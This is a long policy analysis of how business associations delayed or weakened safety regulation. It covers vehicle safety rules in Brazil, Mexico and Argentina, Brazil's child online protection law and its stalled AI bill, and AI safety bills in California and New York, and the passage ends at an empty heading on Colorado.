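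Congress left the timetable to the National Traffic Council (Contran), although one deputy, Hugo Leal, had wanted to write the yearly percentages into the law. For models already on sale, CONTRAN (2009) required airbags in 8% of production in 2010, 15% in 2011, 30% in 2012, 60% in 2013 and 100% from 1 January 2014. New designs had to comply a year sooner. A second CONTRAN resolution set the same percentages for antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so the driver can still steer.

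In May 2013 the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation into cars sold in Brazil. It drew partly on results from Latin NCAP, an independent programme that crash-tests cars sold in Latin America and gives them up to five stars. The cheapest versions of four of Brazil's five best-selling cars had earned one star. The best-seller, Volkswagen's Gol, scored one star without airbags and three with them. The AP also calculated that car occupants in Brazil died at nearly four times the American rate per car. In 2010, 9,059 died in Brazil and 12,435 in the United States, which had about five times as many cars.

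Poor roads and weak traffic enforcement explain part of that gap, as the AP acknowledged. Comparing similar models gives better evidence about the cars' safety. The Nissan March, built in Mexico, scored 7.62 out of 16 in a frontal crash test, while its European counterpart, the Micra, scored 12.7. Nissan attributed the difference to variations between the tests. Alejandro Furas of Global NCAP, an international crash-testing body, replied that the same people had tested both cars in the same laboratory under the same conditions.

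### Six days in December 2013

On 11 December 2013 the finance minister, Guido Mantega, said that Brazil might delay the requirement "by one or two years". He had recently met Anfavea and the car workers' unions. According to the AP's report in Claims Journal, the government worried that the equipment could add more than $600 to the price of the most basic cars, and that jobs would be lost if factories had to stop making models that could not be fitted with it. Anfavea's president, Luiz Moan, said only that the association was "evaluating" the possible delay. The Cities Ministry, which was responsible for car safety laws, said it knew of no plan to change the date.

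Maria Inês Dolci of Proteste, a consumer group, said the phased timetable had given everyone fair warning and that a late change would endanger thousands of people. The following Tuesday, Mantega said the rule would take effect as planned, 41NBC's *Brazil Vows To Press Ahead With Auto Safety Laws* reported.

A narrower proposal would have given a two-year exemption only to the Kombi, a van that Volkswagen had assembled in Brazil since the 1950s. According to the trade publication Just Auto, the idea came from the metalworkers' union in São Bernardo do Campo, which represented the workers who built the van. The union argued that the Kombi had not been designed for airbags or antilock brakes and would be hard to re-engineer. Mantega welcomed the suggestion, but the traffic council refused the exemption and reaffirmed its 2009 resolutions, according to The Truth About Cars' *Junkyard Find*.

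It makes sense that a union proposed this and Anfavea did not, because an exemption for one van would have helped Volkswagen and its workers but not the other carmakers, which had spent money on their own models or withdrawn them. Ford had already dropped its Courier pickup, and Fiat stopped making the Mille, a version of a 1983 car. General Motors kept the Chevrolet Celta, one of the one-star cars, and added the equipment.

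### How much did public criticism matter?

Just Auto credits negative media and public comment with ending the Kombi's chance of a reprieve. The speed of the reversal fits that account, since prices, jobs and the difficulty of refitting old models did not change in six days. Both December stories also repeated the comparison of death rates from the AP's investigation.

But the delay had other weaknesses. Carmakers already had to fit the equipment to 60% of their production in 2013, so they had done much of the work and a postponement would have saved them less. Mantega also lacked the support of the ministry in charge. For airbags, the 2009 law may have left the council less freedom than it had with a rule entirely its own, because the Senado Federal's text of the Traffic Code applies the requirement to existing models from the fifth year after the council sets its timetable.

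The council did give carmakers more time on anti-theft devices. On 18 December, the day after Mantega backed down, it extended those deadlines by 180 days in CONTRAN's *Resolução nº 472 de 18 dezembro de 2013* (2013), citing carmakers' need for more time. Officials had less reason to refuse this delay, since a late anti-theft device is unlikely to kill anyone, but it shows that the council was willing to move a deadline for the industry days before the airbag rule took full effect.

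Public criticism probably determined the timing of the reversal, and perhaps caused the reversal itself. Mantega helped provoke the criticism by announcing the idea to reporters when the deadline was three weeks away, a consumer group was involved in the issue and there had been recent crash tests.

The rule was less successful on strength than on timing. In 2013 Brazil had no crash-test laboratory of its own, and carmakers ran the tests themselves and sent the government the results. Officials did not spot-check cars from the production line. Airbags and antilock brakes also cannot make up for a weak car body. The JAC J3, which had both, scored one star in a crash test. In November 2024 Latin NCAP (2024) gave zero stars to a Brazilian-built Citroën with two airbags and stability control.

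### Brazil's postponement of stability control

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to keep a car from skidding. Brazil's traffic council, CONTRAN, adopted a rule requiring it in December 2015. *ESP mandatory in Brazil from January 2024*, from the industry data service MarkLines, gives 2022 as the planned date. In October 2020, CONTRAN's *Resolução nº 799, de 22 de outubro de 2020* (2020) moved the dates for existing designs to 2023 for half of production and 2024 for all of it. The resolution also changed the dates in five other safety resolutions, including one on daytime running lights and emergency-braking signals, and the council gave no reason for the changes.

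It did not name anyone who had asked for the change either. Carmakers probably had, although the evidence is indirect. In March 2020 the national traffic department, DENATRAN, postponed its deadlines for safety labels on cars, and its *Portaria nº 798, de 31 de março de 2020* (2020) cites the pandemic's economic impact on manufacturers and importers. Anfavea was asking for more time on pollution limits in the same period. It also proposed changes to safety rules directly to officials. A technical opinion from SENATRAN (2023), the national traffic secretariat, notes that Anfavea had proposed a revision of the seat-belt rule.

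The postponement seems to have attracted little coverage outside official and trade publications, though a full search of Brazilian newspapers might find more. A later change was even less likely to be noticed. Under the council's consolidated rule of March 2022, new designs had needed stability control since January 2020, and a car counted as a new design if its maker had registered it since December 2015 (CONTRAN, 2022). That October the council's president moved the registration cut-off to January 2020, acting alone but subject to the full council's later approval (CONTRAN, 2022). Designs that carmakers had registered between the two dates now fell under the 2023 and 2024 deadlines instead. The official gazette published the change on 31 October, the day after Brazil's presidential run-off.

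In 2020 the pandemic had closed factories and reduced sales, which gave carmakers a real argument they did not have in 2013, so it is hard to attribute the different results to public attention alone. Anfavea's campaign on pollution limits is a useful check because the association made the same argument in the same period but met organised opposition.

Anfavea wanted to delay new limits for heavy vehicles, due in 2022, by up to three years, according to *PROCONVE's deferral can release up to 20% more pollutants into the atmosphere* by IEMA, a Brazilian environmental institute. IEMA calculated that nitrogen oxide emissions would be up to 20% higher than if manufacturers complied on time. Manufacturers had taken part in the 2018 agreement that set the new phase of limits. In 2021 Anfavea took its request for more time to federal prosecutors (Brasil de Fato, *Montadoras vão ao Ministério Público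 para tentar adiar uso de tecnologia limpa*, 2021).

Carmakers obtained much less for cars. The environment agency, Ibama, gave them three extra months to finish vehicles that lacked parts, according to Mercado&Consumo's *Montadoras ganham 3 meses para concluir produção de carros mais poluentes* (2022). Prosecutors had objected even to that, because the industry had known the date for three years. The comparison is not exact, since different agencies handle pollution and car safety, but it suggests that the pandemic alone was not enough to win a long delay.

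Once the safety rules existed, Anfavea also used them to argue against commercial imports of used cars. In *Importação de Veículos Automotores Usados*, a presentation to a congressional hearing, the association's technical director opposed these imports partly because the cars did not meet Brazilian safety standards (Joseph, 2021). Joseph added that manufacturers would meet 17 new safety requirements between 2021 and 2026.

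Argentina also postponed stability control, and carmakers' request for that delay is documented. The fleet-management publication Global Fleet's *New stability control law to impact South America car choice* reports that 11 car brands pushed to delay the requirement, which moved from 2020 to 2022. The brands appear to have acted in their own names.

### Mexico's 2016 standard

Mexico's economy ministry published a draft safety standard for new cars in February 2015, took comments for 60 days and published the final version in May 2016. Basic equipment such as seat belts, headrests and headlights had to comply 180 days later. Secretaría de Economía's *Norma Oficial Mexicana NOM-194-SCFI-2015, Dispositivos de seguridad esenciales en vehículos nuevos* (2016) gave carmakers three more model years to meet the requirements for frontal and side crash tests, antilock brakes and seat-belt reminders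 in new types of car, and four more in types already on sale. The crash tests would therefore not cover every new car until 2020, and the standard did not require stability control.

Latin NCAP and Global NCAP called the long lead time "completely unnecessary" because Mexican factories already exported cars to Europe and the United States that met the new standards (Latin NCAP, *Latin and Global NCAP disappointed by the Mexican Government's long delay*, 2016). In Just Auto, Furas accused the government of going along with "the delaying tactics of the auto industry" and ignoring the health secretary, who had wanted safer cars sooner. David Ward of Global NCAP noted that Argentina, Brazil and Ecuador had all committed to requiring stability control.

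The export argument is strong but incomplete. Factories that build a safe car for Europe have the engineers and equipment to build one for Mexico, but an old model made for the home market may need a redesign. One such model, Nissan's Tsuru, had scored zero stars and was still on sale. In *Mexico Ramps Up Security Requirements for Light Vehicles* (2016), the law firm Butzel explained the later dates as time for the industry to modify its production platforms. It also described the standard as a watered-down version of American and European rules. Shortening the lead time only for cars that already had an export version would have met much of the industry's concern.

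AMIA, the Mexican carmakers' trade association, helped to draft the standard. The ministry lists it as a participant, along with associations of car dealers and parts makers. The ministry also lists Latin NCAP, the consumer group El Poder del Consumidor and road victims' organisations. The list does not record what each participant asked for, so the claim that AMIA obtained the long lead time rests on inference and on its critics' statements. Participants needed more than a seat in a working group to get what they wanted, since the safety groups had one and were "very disappointed" with the result.

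Several enforcement details suited carmakers. Carmakers' own laboratories may issue the test reports, and the ministry cannot require a second test of equipment that already has a valid report. If officials do not answer an application within 30 working days, the car counts as approved. Accepting foreign test reports saves money without weakening the rule, but automatic approval can let an unsafe car through when officials are short of staff.

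Suppliers' interests differed from carmakers'. In 2016 executives from the parts makers Bosch and ZF joined the launch of a campaign for stability control in Mexico, according to Portal Automotriz's *Anuncian Stop The Crash México 2016*. That year's standard did not include it. Mexican Laws in English's *NOM-194-SE-2021, Safety devices for new light vehicles* dates the replacement standard to October 2022, and it took effect in March 2023. El Cronista's *Atención conductores porque se viene un nuevo gasto extra* lists stability control among the new standard's requirements.

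### The cases side by side

The salience column below is a judgement from the coverage described above, because nobody has counted news stories or polled voters on these rules.

| Rule | Association's position | Salience | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, airbags and antilock brakes | Anfavea met the minister, then said it was "evaluating" a delay | High in December 2013 | Nearly five years, in yearly steps | Took full effect on time |
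| Brazil, stability control | Anfavea's request is likely but not on record | Apparently low | About six years, then eight | Postponed by two years |
| Mexico, crash tests and antilock brakes | AMIA helped to draft the standard; its demands are not on record | Some criticism, mainly from safety groups | Three or four model years after the standard took effect | Full effect only in 2020, no stability control |
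| Argentina, stability control | 11 brands asked for a delay | Unclear | Two years longer than planned | Postponed from 2020 to 2022 |

The pattern fits the theory that business does better when few people are watching, but four cases cannot rule out other explanations. The airbag rule was also the only one whose opponents waited until the last three weeks to try to delay it. In Mexico and Argentina, nobody had to take back a promise just before a deadline. When officials write a delay into the first version of a rule, it is less likely to cause controversy because newspapers have no earlier date to compare it with.

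### What a year's delay costs

Global NCAP and the Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the Transport Research Laboratory, a British research organisation, to estimate how many deaths and serious injuries among car occupants Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico could prevent between 2016 and 2030 by adopting minimum United Nations safety rules and consumer crash testing. The main rules covered seat belts and their anchorages, frontal crashes and side crashes. Latin NCAP's *More Than 440,000 Deaths And Serious Injuries Could Be Prevented* (2016) gives the estimate as up to 40,000 deaths, 400,000 serious injuries and $143 billion in costs avoided.

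The average over the 15 years is about 2,700 deaths and 27,000 serious injuries prevented a year. A year's delay probably does more harm than this, because a rule for new cars protects few people at first and more as old cars leave the road. Suppose each year's new cars prevent the same number of deaths in every year up to 2030. One year's worth of safer cars is on the road in 2016, two in 2017 and fifteen in 2030. Since 1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120, each year's cars prevent 40,000 ÷ 120, or about 333, deaths a year. If the rule starts a year late, the cars sold in 2016 lack the protection for all 15 years, and about 5,000 more people die by 2030. The same calculation gives 50,000 more serious injuries.

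These figures are upper limits for four countries combined. TRL's estimate is a maximum, its sponsors were campaigning for the rules, and some carmakers would have improved their cars anyway. Mexico's share would be much smaller. The calculation does not cover Brazil's two-year delay to stability control, which was not one of the main rules in the estimate.

Carmakers' savings are easier to estimate for stability control. Latin NCAP put the cost of installing it at about $60 a car. Mexicans bought 172,848 cars without it in the first nine months of 2023, or 17.7% of all sales, according to El Poder del Consumidor's *Fichas de seguridad vehicular 2023-2024* (2023). At $60 each, carmakers saved about $10 million, which is little for an industry that sold almost a million cars in that time.

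So the price of the part probably isn't the main reason carmakers ask for a delay. When Argentina's rule took effect in 2022, it barred the existing versions of more than 20 models, including the Fiat Mobi, the Renault Kwid and the Volkswagen Gol Trend. A two-year postponement had let their makers keep selling them without a redesign.

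## Why did Brazil pass a child-safety law in weeks while its AI bill stalled?

In late 2024 Brazil's Senate sent two technology bills to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. One made online services responsible for protecting children, and the other regulated artificial intelligence. The child protection bill became law in September 2025, but the AI bill was still in the Chamber in October 2026. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president since February 2025, decided when deputies would vote, so he could hold up either bill.

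The Chamber eventually passed a third bill, on competition in digital markets, that much of Brazilian business openly opposed. It is not a safety rule, but it is a useful comparison.

| | Child protection (PL 2628/2022) | AI (PL 2338/2023) | Digital markets (PL 4675/2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | A senator | The Senate's president | The federal government |
| First Senate approval | Late 2024 | 10 December 2024 | Not yet |
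| Chamber vote | 20 August 2025 | None by October 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| Latest known state | Law since 17 September 2025 | Waiting in the Chamber | Going to the Senate |

### Three weeks after a video

Senator Alessandro Vieira filed the child protection bill on 18 October 2022. A broad coalition of civil-society groups supported it, but few other people noticed it for nearly three years. On 6 August 2025 the YouTuber Felipe Bressanim Pereira, known as Felca, published a video about the exploitation of children online. According to the Centro de Tecnologia e Sociedade's guide *ECA Digital*, he described how recommendation algorithms spread sexualised content involving children. Bousso and Kasputis point out in *Inside Brazil's child online safety bill* that the bill gained momentum only after the video.

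The Chamber agreed to treat the bill as urgent on 19 August and passed it the next day. The Senate approved the Chamber's version, with changes, on 27 August. Both houses used symbolic votes, in which the chair announces the result and nobody records how each member voted. President Lula signed the law three weeks later.

This sequence is good evidence that attention changed the timing, because Congress already had the bill. But Motta may also have wanted a popular bill then. Earlier that month, opposition deputies had occupied the Chamber's podium to protest against the house arrest of the former president, Jair Bolsonaro, and both sides could support protecting children. The video would probably have had less effect if Congress had needed to write a law from scratch.

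### What the child protection law gave platforms

The law covers services designed for children and those they are likely to use. Platforms must give parents tools to limit screen time and switch off personalised recommendations. Accounts of users under 16 must be linked to a guardian's. App stores and operating systems must check users' ages. Companies may not profile children for advertising.

Platforms had long defended a rule in Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil, under which they were generally liable for a user's post only if they ignored a court order to remove it. The Supreme Court had already weakened that rule in June 2025. For content that harms children, the new law requires platforms to act on a complaint without waiting for a court order.

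Video game companies came closer to winning a concession. The Chamber softened a ban on loot boxes, in-game purchases whose contents the player learns only after paying. Its version would have allowed them under conditions such as published odds and spending limits. This would have protected a source of income for game companies, although it is unclear who asked for the change. Access Partnership's *Brazil Approves Landmark Digital Child Protection Bill* (2025) recounts that the Senate's rapporteur, the member responsible for the bill's text, strongly objected and that the Senate restored the ban a week later.

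Companies also ended up with less time to comply. Congress had given them a year, but when Lula signed the law, he cut this to six months, which moved the start date from September 2026 to March 2026. He did so through a provisional measure, which has immediate force but lapses unless Congress approves it. In the car cases, by contrast, officials who changed a deadline nearly always made it later.

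The companies can still try to influence the law through the data protection agency, ANPD, which enforces it and can write supplementary rules, for example on how to check a user's age. Only providers with more than a million child users in Brazil must publish twice-yearly reports.

### How the AI bill sorts risks

Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the AI bill when he was president of the Senate. It would ban systems of "excessive risk", such as autonomous weapons and systems that use people's personality or past behaviour to predict whether they will commit crimes. High-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, would be legal, but the companies responsible would have to document how they manage data and prevent discrimination. The rules for other systems would be lighter.

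Much therefore depends on which systems count as high-risk and who can add to the list. The Lula government wanted regulators to add new uses as the technology developed. The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and technology companies wanted oversight to cover only the risks that the law named. Congress would then have to pass a new law for every addition, which opponents could try to block at the same veto points.

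The bill also became weaker before senators voted. Earlier drafts required a company to assess the risk of any AI system before releasing it. According to BNamericas' *Brazil's AI bill ready for vote*, the final Senate text made this optional, except for generative systems and general-purpose ones. A company that skips the assessment may not learn that its system is high-risk, and the consumer group Idec objected that the change would make it harder to prevent harm.

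### What industry asked for

Business associations were divided on the AI bill. Febraban, the banks' federation, supported the final Senate text. ABES, the association of software companies, thought the text had improved but wanted it to cover only high-risk, excessive-risk and general-purpose systems. ABES and 13 other associations, including those for startups and data centres, warned in an open letter that the copyright rules could make it unfeasible to train AI in Brazil.

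The CNI's own demands are on record in a presentation to the Chamber from August 2025, Pastl Pontes (2025), *Considerações Competitividade e Ecossistema*. Its examples are mostly industrial, including mining trucks, driver-assistance systems and a robot that removes weeds. The CNI argued that AI runs through all of these products and that the bill would regulate it from design onwards, even where the risk was low. It asked Congress to:

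- exclude low-risk and medium-risk uses;
- reduce requirements for algorithmic impact assessments, which examine a system's likely effects on people;
- leave technical rules and inspections to the regulators of each sector;
- allow companies to train AI on Brazilian works.

The CNI also objected to the principles of precaution and prevention, which it called an improper import from environmental law. It warned of lost investment, an exodus of skilled people and a weak industry, but did not estimate the size of these effects. The warning appeals to structural power, and it may carry more weight than a similar warning about a car standard because the bill also covers AI development.

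The CNI had mixed success in the Senate. In *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil's AI Regulation* (2024), a story by the Brazilian news outlet Núcleo carried by the Pulitzer Center, Rafael Zanatta of the research group Data Privacy Brazil said the CNI had significant influence on the bill. But the industry ministry said senators had not fully accepted its proposals, and the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, rejected some of them.

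Gomes did accept an amendment from Senator Marcos Rogério that took systems for recommending and distributing content, including the algorithms of YouTube, TikTok and Meta, off the high-risk list. Reporters Without Borders blamed the change on pressure from technology companies and far-right parties. A handful of companies therefore won a narrow exemption that mattered a great deal to them, even though the peak association lost part of a broad argument.

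The exemption also allows a fairly close comparison of one technology under two levels of public attention. In December 2024, when the public argument over the bill was mostly about copyright and censorship, senators removed recommendation algorithms from the strictest legal category. Eight months later, after a video had shown millions of people what these algorithms could do, Congress required platforms to let parents switch them off. The two duties differ, and the second protects only children, so the comparison is imperfect, but it still fits the theory of quiet politics better than a comparison of the two bills as a whole does.

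### Why companies spoke through associations

Technology companies had opposed an earlier bill, the "fake news" bill (PL 2630/2020), in their own names. It would have made platforms more responsible for illegal content. In May 2023, as the Chamber prepared to vote on it, Google put a link on its Brazilian home page to a message against the bill. The rapporteur asked for a postponement, and the bill never recovered. Telegram sent its users a similar message a week later.

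The campaign worked, but it prompted legal action against Google and Telegram. The justice ministry's consumer office ordered Google to label its message as advertising. Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes made Telegram delete its message and opened an investigation into executives of both companies.

On the AI bill, the companies worked through associations, law firms and lobbying groups. They have not explained why they changed tactics, but the investigation gave them an obvious reason to avoid another public fight. The AI bill affected many more industries, so the CNI would probably have lobbied on it anyway. A manufacturer that uses AI to make its trucks safer is also a more sympathetic opponent of regulation than a social network.

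Working through associations also makes influence harder to trace. Senate sources told Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that technology companies drafted amendments for senators. Núcleo asked who had visited the Senate during the committee's last meetings, but the Senate's security department refused to say because it treated visitors' names as personal information.

### The AI bill's missed dates

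Motta and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur for the AI bill, agreed on a timetable for 2026. Ribeiro would deliver his report on 19 May and deputies would vote on 27 May, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). They missed both dates. In early June Motta aimed for a committee vote by 9 June, and PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026) reports that he expected the full Chamber to vote by the end of the month.

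On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote on the AI bill that week. Ribeiro had not finished the report, other bills were blocking the agenda, and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

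It is hard to say how much of this delay business caused. Neither Motta's explanation nor TozziniFreire's mentions an association asking for a delay. The CNI's 2025 demands are about the bill's strength, not its timing. An unfinished report can mean that a rapporteur is still bargaining with lobbyists or, equally, that the parties disagree.

The delay has given the CNI part of what it asked for, because regulators in individual sectors are writing their own rules. In February 2026 the Federal Council of Medicine adopted an AI resolution that takes effect about six months later. It bars AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients and leaves the final decision to a doctor. The telecoms regulator has set principles for AI in its sector. But the CNI also listed competing regulations among the harms it feared, so it may not welcome a long period without a general law.

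Deputies also kept working on smaller AI bills. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved one on consumer rights, with duties on transparency, human review of automated decisions and audits against discrimination (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)). Industry could face some of the same duties as in the stalled bill through several narrower laws.

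### The digital markets bill

The government's digital markets bill would let Cade, Brazil's competition authority, impose special duties on very large platforms before they break the law, whereas it now mostly acts after finding a violation. Cade could require a company to open its devices to other app stores or stop it from favouring its own services. *Câmara vota PL das Big Techs; entenda o que pode mudar* (Lopes, 2026) gives the revenue threshold as R$5 billion a year in Brazil or R$50 billion worldwide. Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft could all qualify.

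The evidence that lobbyists wanted delay is stronger for this bill than for the AI bill. At the start of July 2026 the rapporteur, Aliel Machado, reduced the number of companies the bill would cover and loosened their duties to weaken business opposition. Days later, lobbyists for large technology companies tried to persuade deputies not to vote before the winter recess. Jornal de Brasília's *Big techs usam PL das Fake News como fantasma contra regulação* (2026) reported that they compared the bill to the "fake news" bill. The Chamber did not vote before the recess.

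Motta postponed the vote on 17 November because the parties had not agreed on a text. A week later Machado announced a second postponement, although he had just presented a new version that sought agreement with the parties and with business. He promised not to accept "lobby, lies and attacks" (Altoé, *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais*, 2026). On 2 December he narrowed the bill again, this time to reduce resistance from industry and the financial sector (Jornal de Brasília, *Relator aumenta restrições em PL dos mercados digitais*, 2026).

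The last change would place a company under special supervision only if it met all six criteria, such as control over data and users' dependence on its platform, rather than at least four. The company would still have to pass the revenue threshold. If a large platform had an 80% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would have about a 90% chance of meeting at least four but only a 26% chance of meeting all six. The true difference is probably smaller because real criteria overlap, since a company with a lot of market power usually controls a lot of data too. Even so, changing a few words can take a company out of the law's scope without changing the revenue threshold.

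The Chamber passed the bill the next day and sent it to the Senate. Deputies rejected several amendments that would have weakened it further. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, one would have let Cade designate a company only after a final conviction for breaking competition law, and another would have given Congress the final decision on each designation. Deputies also rejected an amendment from the left-wing party Psol that would have stopped companies from charging when Cade orders them to make their systems work with others.

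Opponents of the digital markets bill delayed and weakened it but did not stop it. Machado's concessions may have worked by dividing the opposition, because a bank or manufacturer that no longer expects the law to cover it has less reason to oppose the bill.

### Other explanations for the AI bill's delay

Public attention explains the child protection law's speed quite well. It explains the AI bill's delay less well, partly because that bill also received attention. More than 600 creators, associations and cultural bodies supported its copyright rules, and newspapers reported each postponement. However, no single event turned general interest in AI into a demand for this particular law.

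The Senate's version of the AI bill lets developers use copyrighted works without permission only in limited, non-commercial cases, and rights holders can refuse any other use. Artists and journalists want to keep that protection, while AI developers want to remove it. In August 2026 a congressional advisory council was still debating whether AI companies should pay journalists for their material (Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026)).

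Besides public attention, the best explanation is probably that the AI bill is caught in a dispute between two organised groups that both have public sympathy, which more attention would not settle. The child protection bill had no comparable opponents. But AI companies do not clearly gain from a stalemate, because Brazil's 1998 copyright law has no explicit exception for training AI, and companies that train on Brazilian works without permission risk being sued.

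Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose laws that create federal agencies or give them new functions. A senator wrote the AI bill, so a court might strike down the parts that set up its system of regulators. In December 2025 the government sent Congress a separate bill to fix this, with the ANPD as the system's coordinator.

The AI bill came from a senator and needed an authority to enforce it, which was a real problem but one the government could solve. The child protection bill was in the same position, and Lula named the ANPD as its enforcer by decree on the day he signed the law. The AI bill's system is more complicated because it has to coordinate many existing regulators. Still, the government took a year after the Senate vote to propose a solution, which suggests that it did not treat the AI bill as urgent.

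The 2026 elections explain why nothing happened between July and October of that year, when deputies were campaigning. They don't explain why the AI bill spent all of 2025 in the Chamber, the same year Congress passed the child protection law. The digital markets bill also waited until after the elections, but it passed two months after them.

The AI bill will not lapse when the current Chamber's term ends in early 2027, because the Chamber's rules preserve bills that come from the Senate. But the special committee on the bill will end with the term, so new deputies would have to organise their work on it again.

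Bolsonaro's allies have accused the government of using platform regulation to censor the right. This argument affected the strength of the AI bill in the Senate. Opposition senators feared that its references to "information integrity", meaning reliable and accurate information, would justify controls on speech. The final text often pairs the phrase with "freedom of expression" and no longer lists recommendation algorithms as high-risk.

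After those concessions, concerns about censorship should have been a smaller obstacle in the Chamber, but the AI bill still stalled. The censorship argument also came up over the digital markets bill, although that bill concerns competition. After the vote, Motta felt it necessary to stress that the text forbids any interference with content moderation or free expression (Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*). The censorship argument had less force against the child protection bill, probably because few politicians wanted to defend the content in Felca's video.

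**Pressure from the United States.** In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods, citing Bolsonaro's prosecution and Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. His administration also opened a trade investigation covering Brazil's digital policies. On 25 August he threatened tariffs against countries that regulate American technology companies. Brazil's Senate passed the child protection bill two days later.

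Even at its height, American pressure therefore did not stop a law that affected American platforms. It may have made the government or deputies more cautious about the AI bill, but there is no public sign that it caused any of the missed dates.

The two bills also differed in who was pushing for a vote. In December 2024 Pacheco was both the AI bill's author and the Senate's president, and he rejected attempts to postpone the vote. His term as president ended two months later, and in the Chamber the bill no longer had an author who controlled the agenda. Motta and Ribeiro had less at stake, and no scandal made delay embarrassing for them. The Senate may have approved the bill unanimously as much because of Pacheco's deadline as because senators agreed about AI.

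### AI legislation in Chile and Peru

Chile's government sent Congress an AI bill in May 2024 that, like Brazil's, sorts systems by risk. It had not become law by the end of 2025. Chile also lacked a scandal that made AI legislation urgent, so its experience is consistent with the salience explanation. But both bills could have moved slowly simply because risk-based AI laws are complicated.

Peru moved much faster, adopting a short AI law in July 2023 without anything like Felca's video. But that law mainly declares that the state will promote AI. The government did not approve the detailed regulation until September 2025, and its duties phase in by sector. A law can pass quickly without public attention if it requires little of companies, and the more demanding parts can follow years later.

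## What have business associations won and lost on AI safety law in the United States?

Congress had passed no general AI safety law by early December 2026, but several states had. Business associations have therefore tried to stop or weaken individual state bills, with a good deal of success. They have also asked the federal government to override state AI laws, but so far it has not done so.

### Who lobbies on AI, and how

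More than a quarter of registered federal lobbyists now work on AI at least some of the time. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 such lobbyists in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022, in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, ahead of Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, had 45. If we count each lobbyist once for every client, corporations and their associations made up 82% of the total, and unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the rest.

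Counts like these are a poor guide to influence. Tanglis and O'Grady searched disclosure forms for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "data centers" and "autonomous vehicles". They counted a lobbyist who raised AI once in a year the same as one who worked on nothing else, which probably inflates the Chamber's lead because it lobbies on almost everything. They missed lobbyists who wrote only "energy infrastructure", even if those lobbyists were arguing about data centres. The forms also don't cover lobbying of state governments, which have passed most AI laws. Public Citizen, which campaigns for stricter rules, concludes that lobbyists have "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but the count is not evidence of that. Congress is slow on most subjects, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side with the larger lobbying budget won only about half the time.

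For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about how industry influences American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer discussion towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy to legislators, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine said that companies control what officials learn about their systems. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put some goals ahead of others.

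Wei and colleagues also list "procedural obstruction", such as stalling a standards committee or filing repeated requests for reconsideration. This is the closest to the methods that delayed airbags and child car seats, but it was not among the four mechanisms the experts named most often. AI companies may rarely use it, but there were also few American AI rules to obstruct in 2024. The study also records only how people outside the industry see the industry.

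### California's two bills

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them if a model helped cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

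The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet opposed the bill, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. The AI developer Anthropic asked for changes instead. In August 2024 legislators dropped a planned state agency for the most advanced models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The associations still wanted a veto, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. Some Democratic members of Congress and some AI researchers had also asked for a veto, so it can't be credited to the associations alone.

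Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on a replacement, and a year later he signed Wiener's SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. The law does not require developers to undergo outside audits or be able to shut a model down, and it creates no liability for the harm a model causes.

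The California Chamber and TechNet also opposed SB 53, but lost. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Its duties required little new work from the leading developers, most of which already published some kind of framework. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a year after SB 1047 would have begun to apply, so the veto of SB 1047 resulted in a one-year delay and a much weaker law.

### New York's RAISE Act

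New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology associations lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it for the next six months.

Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after its sponsors agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on releasing risky models, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and moved the start date to January 2027. But the final version is stricter than SB 53 in two ways. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California usually allows, and New York gets a dedicated office to oversee developers.

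SB 53 gave industry a fallback, because companies that had fought a state law in California could now ask New York to copy SB 53. Hochul could sign a safety law that required little new from them. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result.

### Colorado's AI Act

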